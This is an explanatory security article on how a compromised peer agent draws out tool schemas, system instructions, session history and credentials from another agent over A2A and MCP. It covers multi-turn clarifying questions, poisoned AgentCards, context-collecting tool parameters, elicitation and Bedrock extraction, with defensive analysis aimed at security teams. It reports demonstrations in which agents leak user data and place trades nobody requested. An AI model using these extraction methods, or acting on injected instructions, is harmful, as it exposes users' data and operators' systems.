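# How a compromised AI agent extracts tool schemas, session history and tokens from other agents, and how to detect it

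## How cooperating agents exchange work and information

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Companies now connect agents so that one can hand part of its job to another built for a different job. The agents exchange messages, mostly in ordinary language. One agent describes a task, and the other replies with a question or a result.

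An agent that serves an attacker can use those same messages to question its partner during a normal task and obtain the partner's configuration, what its user has told it, or its credentials (anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key or a token). Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one form of this agent session smuggling. The agent that gives the information away is the *target agent*, and the one that extracts it is the *compromised peer*.

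### The parts of an agent

An agent's model takes in and produces only text, so it cannot open a database or send a message by itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the request. The harness also holds the permissions, keeps the logs and assembles the model's next input.

That text is the *context*, which is everything the model can read at a given step. It usually begins with the developer's system instructions, which set out the agent's role and rules. The tool schemas come next, and are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose, parameters and outputs. The session history accumulates after that, and contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the result of every tool call. Messages from other agents are added to this history too, often as tool results.

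The model computes each piece of its reply from the whole context, so a line of the system instructions, a parameter name from a schema or an account number from a tool result ten steps back can all appear in what it writes. Developers do put "keep this confidential" into system instructions, and models often comply. But that instruction is also just text in the context, and how reliably the model follows it depends on its training. The harness is a program, so it can keep a value out of the context altogether. A model cannot repeat a password that it never received, although it may still be able to make the harness use it.

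### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a finance assistant for its customers. (The company, the customer and the details are invented, but the two roles resemble those in Palo Alto Networks' experiments.) The assistant has three tools. `read_portfolio` returns a customer's holdings, `read_profile` returns her personal details and `place_order` buys or sells shares. The assistant also has an access token for the company's account service, and none of the tools works without it. The token may be stored in the harness, which attaches it to each call. It may also be in the context, because a developer wrote it into the system instructions or a tool printed it in a result.

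A customer has been talking to the assistant for ten minutes. She asked for her holdings, which the assistant fetched, and mentioned that she wants to sell some shares before she buys a flat in the spring. All of this is now session history. Then she asks how the market for chip makers is doing. The assistant has no tool for news, so it delegates a market summary to an outside firm's research agent.

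The research agent needs only the topic, and maybe a time period and a length, to summarize the chip market. It has no use for the customer's holdings, her plans for the flat, the three tool schemas or the token.

### One task through A2A

The two agents communicate over Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages. The agent that hands over work is the client agent, here the finance assistant, and the one that takes it on is the remote agent, here the research agent. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. He warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, now has the wrong field names. More than 150 organisations supported the standard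 by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

The finance assistant's harness first fetches the research agent's AgentCard, a small structured file named `agent-card.json` at a fixed path on the research firm's domain. The A2A specification requires the card to contain a `name`, a `description`, a `version`, the agent's `capabilities`, the formats it takes and returns, a list of `skills`, and `supportedInterfaces`, which lists the addresses where clients can reach the agent. Optional fields cover login requirements (`securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements`) and cryptographic `signatures`. Each skill has a description, tags and sometimes example requests, all of which the remote agent's operator can word freely. The public card has no field for the agent's system instructions or its model.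 Some agents also offer a more detailed extended card to clients that have logged in.

The finance assistant then needs a credential for the research agent, separate from its token for the account service. A2A leaves obtaining this credential to a process outside the protocol. The harness then sends the credential with every request, normally in a header that the model does not need to see.

Now the task can open. The harness calls `SendMessage` with a message that has an identifier, a `role` and one or more `parts`. A part can hold text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The role is `ROLE_USER`, which is a slightly misleading name: it marks the message as coming from the client's side, and no human needs to have typed it. The research agent may answer a simple request with a single message and be done. For anything longer it creates a `Task` with its own `id`, and with a `contextId`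 that groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. (The "context" in `contextId` is this grouping, and has nothing directly to do with the text in front of a model.)

By default, the call then blocks, and the client gets its response when the task ends or stops to wait for something. According to one passage of the specification, the call returns immediately, but this contradicts the later definition of the `returnImmediately` setting. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same version, and Ghumare's guide both match the definition.

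Suppose the research agent cannot tell whether the customer wants American or Asian chip makers. It moves the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a message with its question. In the specification's example, a travel agent receives a request to book a flight and asks which two cities to fly between. Such questions are a normal part of the protocol, and without them agents would waste a lot of work on wrong guesses.

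The official description of this state refers to additional *user* input, but the protocol does not require the agent receiving the question to get the answer from a person. The finance assistant's model can write the answer itself from its context, and in many systems the agent is there to do exactly that. No standard field of a task or message limits the subject of the question, the length of the answer or the number of rounds of questions.

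The finance assistant replies with a second `SendMessage` that carries the same `taskId`. The remote agent's server works out the matching `contextId` and must reject a message if the two don't match. This check keeps conversations from getting mixed up, but it doesn't cover the content of the reply, which carries the finance assistant's information to the other firm. The research agent can then resume work or ask again.

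When the summary is ready, the task reaches `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and the text arrives as an `Artifact`, the A2A object for finished output. Under the specification, results should go in artifacts and conversation in messages. A task's `history` field holds messages exchanged along the way, but the remote agent decides which ones to keep there, so a client that needs a full record has to make its own. The finance assistant reads the artifact and writes the customer an answer. She sees that answer, but Palo Alto Networks points out that a production chat window would probably show her none of the exchange between the agents.

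Version 1.0 has nine task states, and the client's options depend on which group the current one belongs to.

| Group | States | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`, `TASK_STATE_WORKING` | Wait, check progress or try to cancel |
| Interrupted | `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` | Supply the missing input or authorisation, or try to cancel |
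| Terminal | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, `TASK_STATE_FAILED`, `TASK_STATE_CANCELED`, `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` | Read the outcome; further messages to the task return an error |
| Placeholder | `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED` | Nothing; the state is unknown |

A terminal state ends the task but not necessarily the conversation. The client can start a new task under the same `contextId`, and the research agent may use information from earlier in that conversation.

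One of A2A's stated goals is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. The protocol has no operation for reading another agent's system instructions or its conversation with its own user. But a text part can hold any text, so if the finance assistant's model copies a tool schema into its reply, A2A will deliver it like any other reply.

### MCP and the word "stateless"

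The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to other agents. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides MCP into a host (the AI application), a client inside the host, and servers that offer the tools. The finance assistant might well reach its three tools through MCP and the research agent through A2A.

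Palo Alto Networks describes MCP servers as generally stateless, meaning that they handle each call in isolation, and concludes that they are poorly suited to attacks that unfold over several turns. The description fits the current protocol better than the old one. The revision of 28 July 2026, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), removed the opening handshake and the session header, so every request now stands alone. But the conclusion has become weaker. A server can still carry state between calls by issuing a handle that the model passes back as an argument. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server can also answer a call with the result type `input_required` and a list of what it still needs, which the client supplies when it retries. This closely resembles the A2A exchange about chip makers. Palo Alto Networks also notes that MCP servers typically run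 no AI model and so cannot adapt their questions, but this describes how people usually build them. Ghumare writes that in practice the same server often does both jobs.

### Prompt injection and trust boundaries

Because instructions and other material share one context, a model cannot always reliably distinguish its developer's instructions from text in a document that only looks like an instruction. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this by placing text in the model's input that makes it follow them instead of its rightful user or developer. Harnesses can label each passage with its origin, and developers can train models to respect the labels. This helps, but whether an injected instruction is followed still depends on the model.

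Palo Alto Networks lists AgentCard descriptions and MCP tool descriptions among the places where an attacker can inject text. If the finance assistant's model reads a dozen AgentCards to pick a research agent, it takes in text from a dozen outside operators before it opens a task. The research agent's questions and finished summary also enter the model's context.

A *trust boundary* is the line between components that one party controls and components that it does not. In the example it runs between the finance assistant's harness and the research firm's server. On its own side the company can read the logs, rewrite the system instructions and revoke the token. Of the other side it sees only what comes back. (Palo Alto Networks uses the term for the area inside the line.)

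The same researchers consider the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems right about hostile agents, which an outsider cannot simply register in such a system. However, outside text can enter the system more easily than an outside agent can. Even if the company had built its own research agent, that agent would still read web pages written by strangers.

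### How a peer becomes compromised

An attacker can build the research agent itself to collect information. It may well deliver decent market summaries so that others keep using it. It can also impersonate a reputable agent by copying that agent's name and skills into its AgentCard, or by using an address that differs from the real one by a letter.

An attacker can also take over a peer agent built by an honest firm by breaking into the firm's servers, or gaining access to the account it uses to publish updates, and changing the agent's code or system instructions. The agent's address, certificate and login all stay valid. From outside, this looks much like an owner turning a trusted agent to malicious use, since in both cases the agent works properly for months and then behaves differently after an update.

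Text can also mislead the peer. In this case, the research firm's agent opened a web page about chip makers and followed an injected instruction in it to find out more about whoever asked for the summary. Nobody has tampered with the firm's software, and its staff don't know anything is wrong. The compromise may last only until the page drops out of the agent's context, unless the agent has saved the instruction in longer-term memory.

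Identity checks address only part of this problem. Signing the AgentCard exposes an impostor if the client verifies the signature against a key it has reason to trust. Palo Alto Networks recommends signed cards but concedes that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. An agent misled by a web page would also pass the check. In all these cases, the finance assistant may receive a task in `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` with a polite question attached, just as it would from an honest peer.

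## Listing what a peer could take and what it is worth

Before the finance assistant's developers can protect anything, they need to know what the assistant holds when the research agent's question arrives. They can start most simply by running a typical task, such as the chip-market summary, and saving the exact text that the harness gives the model just before it replies.

The developers also have to list the data each tool returns and every file that the harness or a tool can open, because the assistant can fetch data that isn't in the saved text. For example, the customer's personal details are not in the context yet, but a question from the research agent might be enough to make the assistant look them up with `read_profile`. For each item, the developers write down what an attacker could do with it and whether the company could undo the loss.

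### Tool schemas

The model needs each tool's schema to choose a tool and fill in the parameters. Here is an invented schema for `place_order`, in roughly the form that MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "description": "Buy or sell shares through ORDERHUB-2. Orders above 25,000 EUR need approval from the duty desk.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {
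        "type": "string",
        "description": "Account number returned by read_profile"
      },
      "symbol": { "type": "string" },
      "side": { "type": "string", "enum": ["buy", "sell"] },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer" },
      "desk_override": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "symbol", "side", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

This tells a stranger the company's internal name for its trading system, `ORDERHUB-2`, and the name of the team that approves large orders, the duty desk. Neither name is dangerous alone, but an email to the duty desk about a stuck `ORDERHUB-2` order would look as if a colleague had written it. The description also states a limit, so an attacker who controlled the assistant would know to keep each order below 25,000 euros. The note on `account_id` reveals that a second tool returns account numbers.

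Another parameter, `desk_override`, is optional and has no description. Its name suggests that it skips the approval. Perhaps a developer added it for support staff and forgot that the model would receive it too.

*Tool Definitions* describes what attackers gain from such details. It is part of ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. An attacker can learn from a list of tools which actions the agent can carry out, which data sources it can reach and whether it can send data out, such as by email. An attacker with several possible targets can use this to pick the most valuable one. Some schemas contain much less. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a sample for a legal search tool whose only parameters are a query and the number of cases to return.

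An attacker cannot place an order with the schema alone. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security training company SecureFlag, describes a scenario in which the attacker extracts tool schemas but no credential. The attacker gets tool names and parameters to target in later attacks. The company whose schema was taken can undo most of this loss by removing `desk_override` and changing the limit, which makes the attacker's copy out of date.

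The theft of a schema is much worse if a developer has written a password or key into it. Auth0, which sells login software, says in its post *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets* that a secret in a schema enters the context without an error or a log entry.

### System instructions and other configuration

The system instructions are in the assistant's context at every step. The rest of the configuration (the model settings, the service addresses and the list of connected agents) is mostly in files. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, names typical files, such as `mcp.json` for tool connections. If one of the assistant's tools can open files, a peer may be able to obtain these too.

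An attacker may not need the files to learn an agent's configuration. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* lists asking the agent "What tools do you have access to?" as one method, and the answers can help with targeting. In one SecureFlag scenario, a support chatbot's system instructions contain the internal code for premium customers and the name of the agent that serves them. An attacker who extracts both can pose as a premium customer. According to MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge*, configuration may also reveal which data sources an agent can access, which points the attacker to customer data or internal policies.

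The company can rewrite its instructions and change its customer codes. If the wording itself was valuable, though, the attacker still has it.

### Session history

The finance assistant's session history contains the customer's holdings and her plans for the flat. A fraudster who reads it would know roughly when she will have a large sum in her account, and could pose as the seller's lawyer and send her new payment details.

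The company can delete its own copy of the conversation and warn her, but it cannot get the attacker's copy back. Some of the information will lose its value as her holdings change and the purchase goes through, but her date of birth, if the assistant has looked it up, will stay the same.

The history may also go back further than the current session, because many agents have a memory that persists between tasks. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory as holding user preferences and summaries of earlier interactions. Zang and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that extracted such memory using only queries to the agent. So the inventory should include everything the harness can load from memory, even if none of it appears in the saved context.

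### Credentials

Ideally the harness holds both the account-service token and the credential for the research agent, and the model never receives them. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that developers often put keys and tokens in configuration files for convenience, although safer storage exists. Hu and colleagues report that credentials are commonly in a file named `.env`, and that a tool installed on the user's device inherits the agent's access to files. Such a tool can read `.env` but typically sees only what the agent passes to it from the conversation. A remote peer, by contrast, takes part in a conversation but cannot open files on the other side.

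However, the target agent may be able to open the file for the peer. *Agent-Mediated Credential Discovery and Harvesting*, a risk description from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists places where a manipulated agent could search for credentials, including configuration files, application logs and code repositories, but gives no actual cases. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes a demonstration from April 2025, in which the security company Invariant Labs built a remote MCP tool with hidden instructions in its description. The credentials were not in the agent's context at the start, but the agent read credential files on the user's machine and sent their contents to the tool's server as an ordinary parameter.

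The same page describes how, in January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of control interfaces for the personal assistant ClawdBot (now OpenClaw) on the public internet. Their configuration contained Anthropic API keys, Telegram bot tokens and Slack credentials. The researcher got the system instructions through the chat window, and noted that an attacker could have copied conversation histories too. The case shows that one badly protected agent can hold every type of item in the inventory, but not how easily another agent could get them, because no peer agent took part.

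If the account-service token is a *bearer token*, anyone who has it can use it without further proof of identity, so an attacker who obtains it no longer needs the assistant. The company can revoke the token and issue a new one, but this does not reverse completed trades or recover data the attacker has already read. The damage an attacker can do before the company revokes the token depends on its lifetime and scope.

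### What is already public

The company may have chosen to make some of these details public. If the finance assistant also accepts work from other agents, it has an AgentCard, which might list a skill as "answers questions about portfolios and places share orders". Anyone can then find out that the assistant trades shares. The card doesn't need to mention `ORDERHUB-2`, the approval limit or `desk_override`. An extended card can contain more, but the company decides what goes into it and which clients may log in to read it.

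Other details are public by accident. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* covers attackers who collect openly accessible configuration files, and an `mcp.json` in a public code repository would be one. The inventory should record such files separately from the AgentCard, because nobody at the company decided to release them. If the assistant uses a tool from an outside firm's public MCP server, anyone who connects to that server can get the tool's schema, so keeping it from the research agent achieves nothing.

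### Is configuration a secret?

Security specialists disagree about how much effort the remaining configuration deserves. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of software security risks, writes in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that the system prompt (its term for the system instructions) "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application and watching how it responds. When disclosure does serious damage, OWASP blames an underlying mistake, such as a password in the instructions or a permission check left to the model.

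OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 list for LLM applications in August. The new edition renames one category Hidden Context Exposure and, as SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports, now includes tool schemas in it. Developers should assume that outsiders can discover anything in that hidden context.

The parameter `desk_override` is a good example of OWASP's argument. If the account service checks that the caller works in support, an attacker who sends the parameter gets an error. Without that check, anyone who guesses the name can skip the approval. Hiding the schema only delays this, so the solution is to add the check.

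The approval limit fits OWASP's argument less well. Even if the account service enforces it perfectly, an attacker who knows the limit can place several orders just below 25,000 euros, each within the rules. A limit like this works better when fewer people know about it. The company can add a limit on the daily total, which would help even against an attacker who has read the schema, but it would rather not publish that limit either.

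Those who want to protect configuration argue that it is useful for reconnaissance, the gathering of information before the real attack. Zang and colleagues tested an attack, ToolSiphon, that acts as an ordinary user and asks an agent many questions to rebuild the documents or database behind one of its tools. The agent may pick the wrong tool for a question, so the attack compares the tools' descriptions and words its questions to fit only the one it wants. With rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, it recovered 74.3% of the records on average across six datasets. Without them, it made up plausible descriptions and still recovered 66.3%.

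So the descriptions helped, but most of the attack worked without them. The attacker always knew roughly what the target tool did and never had its exact name or parameters, so this did not test a full schema. OMNI-LEAK, a study of data leaks in groups of agents, more directly compares attackers who know the schemas with attackers who don't.

Configuration may also be worth protecting as property. Zang and colleagues warn that a competitor could copy clinical guidelines or proprietary research reports from behind an agent's tools and build a rival service. Their argument is mainly about data, but a company that has spent months refining its system instructions could make a similar one. OWASP's argument about access checks does not address this risk, because no check elsewhere in the system stops a competitor from using copied text. Most assistants' instructions are probably not that valuable,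 but a company that believes its own are has a good reason to keep them out of messages to peers.

The disagreement about security is smaller than it first appears. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's new entry treats exposure as making other attacks more effective, with severity ranging from informational to critical. SecureFlag tells developers to assume discovery and also to expose only the tools and parameters that each task needs. The finance company should follow both pieces of advice by building its system as if the attacker had read the whole configuration, and still not sending that configuration to a research agent that only needs a topic. For any line of the configuration, the developers can ask what they would have to change if it appeared on the company's website tomorrow. If they would have to add a missing check or move a misplaced password, they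 should do so now.

### The items in ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Security teams often have to record risks under standard names, so the table uses names from ATLAS, the 2026 OWASP list for applications built on language models (LLM), and the list for agents (ASI) that OWASP (2025) announced in December.

| Item | MITRE ATLAS technique | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Tool schemas | Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure |
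| System instructions, other configuration | Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084); for data sources, Embedded Knowledge (AML.T0084.000) | LLM08:2026 |
| Configuration files already in public | AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0002.002) | LLM08:2026 |
| Session history | None of the techniques in this table | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Credentials in configuration | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083) | LLM02:2026; ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
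| Credentials reached through tools | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) | ASI03 |

Some of these categories fit this case only loosely. The ATLAS text on tool credential harvesting assumes an attacker who already has access to an agent on the victim's system, whereas the research agent is outside and can only send messages. OWASP's agent list has a category for insecure communication between agents, ASI07, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as unauthenticated or unprotected messages. That summary doesn't describe very well a compromised peer that has logged in properly and sends its questions over an encrypted connection.

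ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB grades tool credential harvesting as "demonstrated", and both of its cases, ClawdBot and the Invariant Labs tool, are exercises.

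### Ranking the finance assistant's items

The ranking below is a judgement, because no formula combines harm, lifetime and reversibility into one score. It assumes the account-service token works for many customers and can read accounts and place orders.

| Rank | Item | Harm if an attacker has it | How long it stays useful | Can the company undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account-service token | Reads accounts and trades in customers' names | Until it expires or the company revokes it | The token, yes; data already read, no; trades, perhaps at a cost |
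| 2 | Personal details from `read_profile` | Identity fraud | Years | No |
| 3 | Holdings and the plan to buy a flat | Fraud aimed at this customer | Months | No |
| 4 | Schema of `place_order` | Helps an attacker who has another way in | Until the company changes the tool | Mostly |
| 5 | System instructions | Reveal rules to work around; a rival could copy them | Until the company rewrites them | Partly |
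| 6 | Credential for the research agent | Market summaries at the company's expense | Until the company replaces it | Yes, apart from the bill |
| 7 | AgentCard skills | None beyond what the company accepted | As long as the card is public | Nothing to undo |

The token ranks first, even though it is the easiest of the top three to replace, because while it is valid it also gives access to other customers' personal details and holdings. If it were read-only, limited to this customer and valid for only a few minutes, her personal details would rank first. The research agent's credential ranks near the bottom because the research agent already receives it with every request. It would rank much higher if the company used the same credential for another service.

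The ranking also depends on where each item is. If a tool has printed the account-service token in a result, the token is part of the session history, and the developers have to protect that history as carefully as the token.

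## How a peer draws information out through an ordinary task

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated agent session smuggling with two agents much like those in the invented example. They built a financial assistant that served the user and a malicious research assistant that supplied news. The two communicated over A2A.

The user first asked for an investment portfolio and a profile, so both were already in the session history when the user asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed this request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, and the research assistant then returned the briefing the user had requested.

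In the financial assistant's activity log, row 10 is the request and row 28 is the finished result. Rows 11–27 contain the smuggled conversation, about eight rounds of question and answer in which the financial assistant gradually gave away its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. These rows alternate between `function_call` and `function_response`, the ordinary labels for a tool call and its result.

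The researchers tried to extract the chat history, the system instructions, the list of available tools and the tools' schemas. Afterwards, the research assistant's log contained the financial assistant's capabilities, tool schemas and entire session history. Credentials were not among the items, so the demonstration doesn't show that a peer can get a token by asking for it. But if an earlier tool result in the session had contained a token, it would probably have been leaked with the rest of the history.

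In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had never asked for. Only four log rows separated the request from the result. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew about the `buy_stock` tool, either from public information or from the first attack. This gives some support for keeping schemas out of messages to peers, although the researchers did not test whether the attack would have failed without that knowledge.

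The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works. When Palo Alto Networks published them, it had not seen anyone use the attack in the wild. It still considered the barrier to carrying out the attack low, because the attacker only has to get a victim agent to connect to a malicious peer.

Evidence of real attacks since then is thin and mostly concerns prompt injection in general. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, says the best-known cases are still mostly research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Such pages could mislead an honest peer agent, but they are not evidence of agents questioning each other. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because a company that keeps no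 record of messages between its agents and outside ones would not notice such an attack.

### Why the target agent answers

Palo Alto Networks found no vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself. The attack works because the target agent is expected to answer its partner's questions.

Suppose the research agent in the invented example serves an attacker. It might ask how much the customer knows about chip makers, so it can write at the right level. It might then ask which companies matter most to her and how the finance assistant will use the summary. An honest research agent could ask the same questions, but a full answer to the second lists the customer's holdings, and a full answer to the third may describe `place_order`.

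The finance assistant's model has to decide how much to tell the research agent, with little information to guide it. The research agent can do its job without the customer's holdings, but they might make the summary more useful to her. The model also can't check whether the stated reason for a question is the real one. If it refuses to answer, the task may stay stuck in `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and the customer gets no summary, whereas answering lets the task continue with no apparent problem. A model trained to complete tasks will tend to answer.

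The research agent also benefits from being a partner, because developers often design agents to trust the agents they work with, according to a study cited by Palo Alto Networks. The finance assistant's developers may well have told it in its system instructions to consult the research agent and give it whatever it needs. They would have meant the topic and the time period, but the model may interpret "whatever it needs" more broadly.

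Each question is also small. If the research agent asked for the whole configuration in one message, the model would be more likely to refuse and a filter would be more likely to flag the request than if the agent asked eight unremarkable questions over eight rounds. PointGuard AI's *GhostSplice Reassembles Hidden Attacks Across MCP Messages* describes an experiment with a related technique, in which a malicious MCP server splits an instruction across tool descriptions and later responses. One piece might define a role, another name a file, and another say where to send it. Across several models, the researchers reported substantially higher average compliance with split instructions than with whole ones. PointGuard AI warns that the compliance rates apply only to the tested prompts, models and tools. The experiment also used instructions rather than questions, so it is only indirect evidence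 that small requests are more likely to succeed.

Because the session keeps its state, the research agent doesn't have to plan all its questions in advance. It can ask a general question, find a mention of an approval rule in the answer, and ask about that rule next. A research agent with its own AI model can do this without a human attacker present. Palo Alto Networks points to earlier research in which attacks over several turns were much harder to defend against than single attempts. The finance assistant's own history may also make it more likely to keep answering, because after six answers that history contains six examples of it giving the research agent the information it asked for.

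The customer never agreed to share her plans for the flat, but she can't object because she doesn't see the questions. The exchange in Palo Alto Networks' demonstration was visible only because the researchers used a developer interface that shows every internal step.

### Extraction from agents on Amazon Bedrock

In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, the attacker was an ordinary chatbot user who controlled none of the agents, all of which belonged to the same owner. The researchers used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building and running agents, and a public sample application for managing energy use. In this application, a supervisor agent assigns work to three collaborator agents, which forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak loads.

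In the first of the attack's four stages, the researchers found out how the application distributed requests. Bedrock can send every request through the supervisor, or it can use a router that passes simple requests straight to a collaborator and sends only complicated ones to the supervisor. The researchers identified which setup was in use by sending a message written to produce a different reply in each.

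The researchers then had to discover which collaborators existed. The supervisor had instructions not to disclose information about its tools and agents, so instead of asking directly, they got it to describe in general terms what its collaborators could do. The reply left out the collaborators' exact names but gave enough detail to work out the purpose of each one.

With these descriptions, they could send a message to any collaborator they chose. If the system used a router, they worded the message to fit clearly within that collaborator's field. If the supervisor handled everything, they got it to pass the message on unchanged.

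In the last stage, the researchers carried out three attacks on collaborator agents. In the first, the solar panel agent paraphrased its instructions. It didn't reveal the exact text, but the paraphrase was enough to infer its role, abilities and rules. In the second, the peak load agent described each tool's purpose, required inputs and output, which is most of what a schema contains. In the third, the solar panel agent opened a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund for the attacker.

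The rule against disclosure thus protected the exact wording and names, but much of the meaning still leaked. If the finance company's assistant tells a peer that large orders need a colleague's approval and that "large" means more than 25,000 euros, the attacker has everything useful in that line of the schema. A check that only looks for the original sentence in outgoing messages would miss this disclosure.

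However, Unit 42 tested an application with Bedrock's usual protections off, both the step that checks messages before they reach the agents and Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs. When the researchers switched on the guardrail against prompt attacks, it stopped every attack in the study. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

It is unclear how much of this success would carry over to a malicious peer. The researchers' messages tried to control how the agents processed them, which is what a filter for prompt attacks is designed to detect. But a question about which chip makers interest the customer may contain nothing suspicious. Unit 42 did not test the guardrail against clarifying questions from another agent.

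### Other routes

A compromised peer can get information from the finance assistant without asking questions. The main ways of doing this differ in what the attacker has to control and how the information leaves.

| Route | What the attacker needs | How the information leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | A peer that receives a task | In the target agent's answers |
| Text in an AgentCard | An agent that the target considers for a task | In the task itself or in an extra tool call |
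| Tool parameters | A tool server that the target uses | In the arguments of a normal call |
| MCP requests for input | A tool server, and a client that supports the request | In the client's response to the server |
| Relay | Text that reaches an agent the target trusts | Through the trusted agent or the target's own tools |

### Text in an AgentCard

An agent reads AgentCards before it opens a task, so an attacker's text can take effect before there is any conversation to monitor. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates this with a hotel booking. (Keysight includes a simulation of the attack in CyPerf, a security testing product that it sells.)

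In the demonstration, a host agent collects and stores the AgentCards of several remote agents, at startup or at regular intervals. One card has an instruction hidden in its description. The instruction has no effect until a user submits a booking with a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The host agent then gives its model the booking, all the stored AgentCards and a list of tools, and asks it to plan the next steps. Influenced by the hidden instruction, the model sends the whole booking to the attacker's web address before delegating it to the hotel agent as usual.

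The host agent had a general tool for sending data to any web address. The finance assistant has no such tool, so the same instruction would fail. But its model also writes the text of the tasks it delegates, and a card might lead it to include the customer's profile there. Keysight did not test this version of the attack. Palo Alto Networks also warns that an attacker can write a card's skills and example requests in a way that exposes sensitive context or credentials.

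An attacker may also use an agent's card to get the agent chosen for tasks. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a small test with four dummy agents, one of which converted currencies. Another had a card describing it as good at everything and instructing the host to always give it the task. When the user asked for the dollar value of a pound, the host's model identified the currency agent as the most suitable in its reasoning, but picked the other one. The chosen agent receives any user data included in the task without having to ask for it. The test used one request and a crude card, so it is weak evidence of how often this would work. It does show why an attacker who has taken over a minor agent, such as one that reports the weather, might rewrite its card to claim that it handles portfolios, because the host may then start sending it users' portfolios.

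In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen traces such attacks to the design decision to put the text of an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions. He reports data theft, phishing and spread to other parts of the system, all of which looked normal to the user. Labelling the card text as outside material would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Tool descriptions in MCP are a close parallel, and a client receives them as soon as it connects to a server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls an attack through these descriptions "line jumping" because a malicious server can carry it out before anyone uses a tool. Requiring approval before each tool call would therefore come too late to prevent at least the first effect on the model.

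### Tool parameters that collect context

An attacker who runs an MCP server writes the schemas of its tools, and can add a parameter for information that the tool doesn't need. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a parameter that collects conversation history.

If the finance assistant used an outside firm's MCP server for market data, the tool might reasonably have a parameter for a company name. Suppose it also had a required parameter for background on the user's request. To fill it, the model might briefly summarize the customer's holdings and her plans for the flat, both of which are in its context. The harness would then send that summary to the server as part of a valid call.

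The attacker needs neither a conversation nor an AI model, and the attack works on the first call and every later one. The target model does not have to break any rule it recognises, because it normally fills in required parameters when it uses tools.

Honest developers also create such parameters, since background can help a search tool return better results. A parameter's name and description therefore don't prove bad intent, but the finance company can learn from them what it would be sending. It can read the schema before connecting the tool, which is easier than predicting what a peer will ask. It would have to reread the schema after every update, because an operator can change a tool once others trust it.

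The parameter alone collects what is already in the context. The attacker can also add an instruction to the tool's description that makes the agent look for more, as Invariant Labs did in the demonstration that sent credential files to a server as an ordinary parameter.

### MCP requests for input

MCP also lets a server send requests during a call. In *elicitation*, the server requests information from the user, such as a confirmation or a missing parameter. In *sampling*, it requests text generated by the client's model.

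Model Context Protocol (2026) illustrates elicitation with a tool that asks the user to confirm deleting three files. The customer can refuse if the harness shows her the question. But if the developers let the model answer for her, the server is questioning the model, much as the research agent did.

Since the July 2026 revision, a server may send such requests only while it is working on a request from the client, which was previously a recommendation. According to Model Context Protocol, every elicitation now traces back to something that the user or the user's agent started. The rule stops a server from asking unprompted questions, but it does little against a malicious server that the finance assistant has just called, because an attack through an ordinary task happens while the server is allowed to ask questions.

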